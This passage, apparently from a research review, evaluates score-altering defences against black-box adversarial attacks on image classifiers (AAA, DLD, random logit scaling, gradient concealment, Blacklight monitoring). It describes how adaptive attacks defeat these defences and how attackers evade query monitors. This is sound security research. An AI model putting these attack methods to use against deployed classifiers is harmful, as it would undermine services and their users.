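$$m' = c - \alpha\,(m - c)$$

with $\alpha = 1$ in the standard version, called AAA-linear. For example:

| True margin | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6.1 | 5.9 | 4 | 1 |
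|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported margin | 9 | 10 | 11 | 11.9 | 0.1 | 2 | 5 |

Suppose an attack starts at a true margin of 8. A change that lowers it to 7 raises the reported margin from 10 to 11, so Square undoes the change. A change that raises the true margin to 9 lowers the reported margin, so Square keeps it. A single large change might take the true margin from 8 to 5.9, but the attack then gets stuck, because almost any further decrease in the true margin raises the reported one.

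AAA uses a short optimisation to find logits that give the intended margin while pulling the confidence towards a realistic value. With ten labels, a reported margin of 2 allows any confidence from about 0.45 to 0.88, depending on the other eight logits. With two labels, the margin determines the confidence, so the two aims conflict. The optimisation involves only the logits and made inference about 14% slower, whereas the anti-adversary layer made it eight times slower.

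On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 2,500 queries per image, AAA raised accuracy under the Square attack from 0.09% to 80.59%. An adversarially trained network reached 67.44%. More than half of AAA's 13-point lead comes from its higher accuracy on clean images, 94.84% compared with 87.02%. AAA's accuracy had already fallen to 81.36% after 100 queries, and the next 2,400 lowered it by less than one point.

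AAA makes the network harder to attack with Square, but not more robust. The Square attack found adversarial examples for nearly every picture on the plain network, and nearly all of them should still work with AAA in place. The defended network's robust accuracy is therefore close to zero.

The two defences also work together. Adding AAA to the adversarially trained network raised its accuracy under Square, a common attack, from 67.44% to 80.13% and left its clean accuracy at 87.02%. The tie-breaker argument is strongest here, because adversarial training removes some adversarial examples and AAA makes the rest harder to find with Square.

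### Whether confidence stays useful

A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 0.8. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of pictures with similar confidence. AAA lowered this error from 3.52% to 2.46% on the ordinary network, and from 18.96% to 5.93% on one adversarially trained network. Much of the improvement may come from AAA's target confidence, which uses a temperature tuned on separate pictures. A service could use such a temperature without misleading anyone.

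Boosting pushes confidence towards 1 whether the predicted label is right or wrong. If every picture got a confidence of 1, the calibration error would equal the share of pictures that the classifier gets wrong. For the adversarially trained network above, that would be 8.53%, less than half the original calibration error of 18.96%. But the confidence would no longer distinguish doubtful predictions from safe ones, so a lower calibration error doesn't guarantee more informative confidence.

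A recent defence comes very close to this extreme. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, multiply all the logits by a new random factor for each query. When they drew the factor from the range 0.5 to 1,000, it was almost always above 1, so the defence amounted to boosting confidence by a random amount. The calibration error of a CIFAR-10 network rose from 2.68% to 4.48%, almost exactly its error rate of 4.47%. A second version of AAA lowered the same network's calibration error to 2.20%.

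### Attacks designed for AAA

Chen and colleagues argue that attackers would need extra queries and considerable effort to work out how a service alters its scores. This is less plausible now that the method has been published. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a public benchmark of attacks, already lets people test attacks against both versions of AAA.

An attacker who knows that a score is fully reversed can learn as much from it as from the true score. When Chen and colleagues changed Square to accept changes that raised the reported margin, AAA-linear's accuracy after 100 queries fell from 81.36% to 57.31%. They responded with AAA-sine, which replaces the jumps between intervals with a smooth wave. The same change to Square lowered AAA-sine's accuracy only from 78.34% to 76.41%.

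Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, got further with an attack that lowers the reported margin until that stops making progress, then tries raising it, and keeps alternating. In the example above, raising the reported margin takes the true margin from 8 to 6.1, lowering it takes the true margin across to 5.9, and raising it again moves the true margin towards zero.

They tested this on a network called RegNet-Y with 1,000 ImageNet pictures that it classified correctly, a budget of 0.05 and up to 2,500 queries. They also tried simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse picture to escape a dead end. The noise defence in the table adds small random changes to each input, and DLD is their own defence. Figures are accuracies in percent:

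| Version of Square | No defence | Noise | AAA-sine | AAA-linear | DLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.1 | 49.8 | 61.7 | 79.9 | 76.4 |
| Alternating | 6.9 | 57.6 | 41.5 | 17.5 | 77.7 |
| Annealing | 61.5 | 62.5 | 62.6 | 68.5 | 66.3 |

DLD makes the reported margin alternately rise and fall over short intervals of the true margin, so an attacker can't rely for long on either lowering or raising the reported margin. The lowest robust accuracy measured for DLD was 66.3%, under annealing. But annealing is a weak attack, since even the undefended network kept 61.5% accuracy against it. DLD doesn't change any predicted labels, so any input that fools the undefended network also fools DLD. Its true robust accuracy therefore can't exceed 3.1%, the undefended network's accuracy under standard Square.

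Dashtbani and colleagues built a similar alternating attack and ran it on a CIFAR-10 network defended with AAA-sine. This attack raised Square's success rate from 45.80% to 81.42%, but successful attacks took 2,946 queries on average, about 26 times the average of 115 on the undefended network.

The newest defence of this type changes the returned probabilities to steer attackers in the wrong direction. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) report in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* that it cut the Square attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 99.38% to 30.71%, with a limit of 1,000 queries. The attacks that succeeded took only 11 queries on average, so the defence caused almost no delay on the easiest images.

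Their two adaptive attacks succeeded on 24.04% and 30.12% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 33.83% for plain Square on the same network. Both adaptive attacks target other kinds of defence, so it is still unclear how well this one resists an attack designed for it.

### Noise, random scaling and hidden gradients

Defences that add noise make each score unreliable, but an attacker can query the same picture several times and average the scores. Dashtbani and colleagues found that, against a small amount of input noise, the Square attack succeeded on 56.76% of pictures with one query per step and on 82.70% when it averaged ten.

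Averaging worked less well against their random scaling with factors up to 1,000, raising success only from 36.34% to 42.53%. But averaging is probably the wrong attack here, because they assume that the service returns the scaled logits, and the logit-ratio loss doesn't change when all the logits are multiplied by the same factor. An attacker who used that loss in place of the usual score should get the same value whatever factor the defence drew.

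Gradient-concealing defences have a more basic problem. Pei, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Concealment*, add a tiny, very fast wave to the input, so that the network receives $x + \varepsilon \sin(wx)$ instead of $x$. The gradient is then multiplied by

$$1 + \varepsilon w \cos(wx)$$

For instance, with $\varepsilon = 0.00001$ and $w = 10{,}000{,}000$, no value moves by more than 0.00001, but the multiplier varies between −99 and 101. The predictions hardly change, while the sign of the gradient becomes almost random.

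Pei and colleagues report that up to 63.41% more of the correctly classified pictures survived attack, but the attacks they describe all use gradients. An attacker who can compute a network's gradients normally also has its weights and can delete the wave, while one who sees only a service's outputs doesn't need gradients to attack. The module therefore stops only attackers who could remove it but don't notice it. The anti-adversary layer's gains under gradient-based attacks have the same limitation, so they don't support the realistic-attacker argument.

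### The price of ignoring the scores

An attacker can also ignore scores and use only the predicted label, as RayS does. Chen and colleagues considered this too slow to matter, because label-only attacks needed thousands of queries while score-based ones needed dozens. In one of their tests, which limited perturbations to a Euclidean distance of 1.5, a label-only attack left the undefended network with 94.10% accuracy after 2,500 queries, while the score-based Square attack left it with 0.31%.

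Label-only attacks have since improved. These are query counts for a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet, with a budget of 0.05:

| Attack | What it reads | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square | scores | 74 to 134 |
| ADBA-md | labels | 686 |
| ADBA | labels | 769 |
| HSJA | labels | 1,220 |
| RayS | labels | 1,244 |

Dashtbani and colleagues measured the lower figure for Square, and Javeri and colleagues the higher one. The label-only figures come from *ADBA*. The tests used different images and settings, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that attacking without scores takes about 5 to 17 times as many queries.

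The gap may be shrinking. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses the picture's frequency patterns to choose a better starting direction before sending any queries. The paper reports higher success rates than earlier label-only attacks, especially when queries are scarce.

Attackers can also get around altered scores by using substitute models. Chen and colleagues tested QueryNet, which trains substitutes on the service's answers. It cut the accuracy of the network with AAA to 50.01% after 100 queries, compared with 81.36% under Square. QueryNet needs a large collection of suitable pictures, which some attackers won't have. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) describes a label-only attack that also uses substitute models to guide its search, so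 it needs fewer queries.

### When a delay is worth having

Extra queries matter most when a service limits how many each customer can send. With a limit of 200 pictures a day, Square would typically finish on the first day, while RayS would need about a week. The limit matters less to an attacker who has many accounts, or who needs only one adversarial example and can reuse it indefinitely.

A delay can also give a monitor more time to detect the attack. *Blacklight* (2020) describes a system that looks for a series of suspiciously similar pictures. In tests, it detected every attack after at most 1% of the queries a typical attack needed. When it also rejected the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

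Slowing attackers down helps only when the monitor would catch a long attack but miss a short one. It adds little when the monitor detects attacks within a few queries. *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports that Blacklight detected Square after an average of 2 queries and RayS after an average of 6.5, while the attacks needed 7 and 175 queries. Delay also doesn't help if the monitor never detects the attack, and Liu and colleagues report that Blacklight detected none of theirs.

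A service could achieve the same delay by returning labels without scores. Liu and colleagues note that some medical imaging systems and commercial services already do this, for reasons such as privacy. Withholding scores stops every score-based attack, needs no extra computation and can't change a label.

It also limits what any label-preserving defence can achieve. An attacker can always ignore the scores and run the best label-only attack, so altering the scores can't make a well-informed attacker's job harder than withholding them would. Fu and colleagues accept that their defence neither helps nor hinders label-only attacks.

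The main reason to alter scores instead of withholding them is that customers may need them, for example to decide which predictions a person should check. AAA is designed to keep the scores useful for this. The anti-adversary layer makes them less useful and slows the service down far more than AAA does.

One possible advantage of boosting over withholding scores is that the attacker may not notice it. An attacker who receives no scores knows at once to use a label-only attack such as RayS, but one who receives boosted scores may keep using Square. Square finds far fewer adversarial examples than RayS on the boosted AWP network, so an attacker who never switched would miss many. But RayS is public, and an attacker who sees Square failing has an obvious reason to try it.
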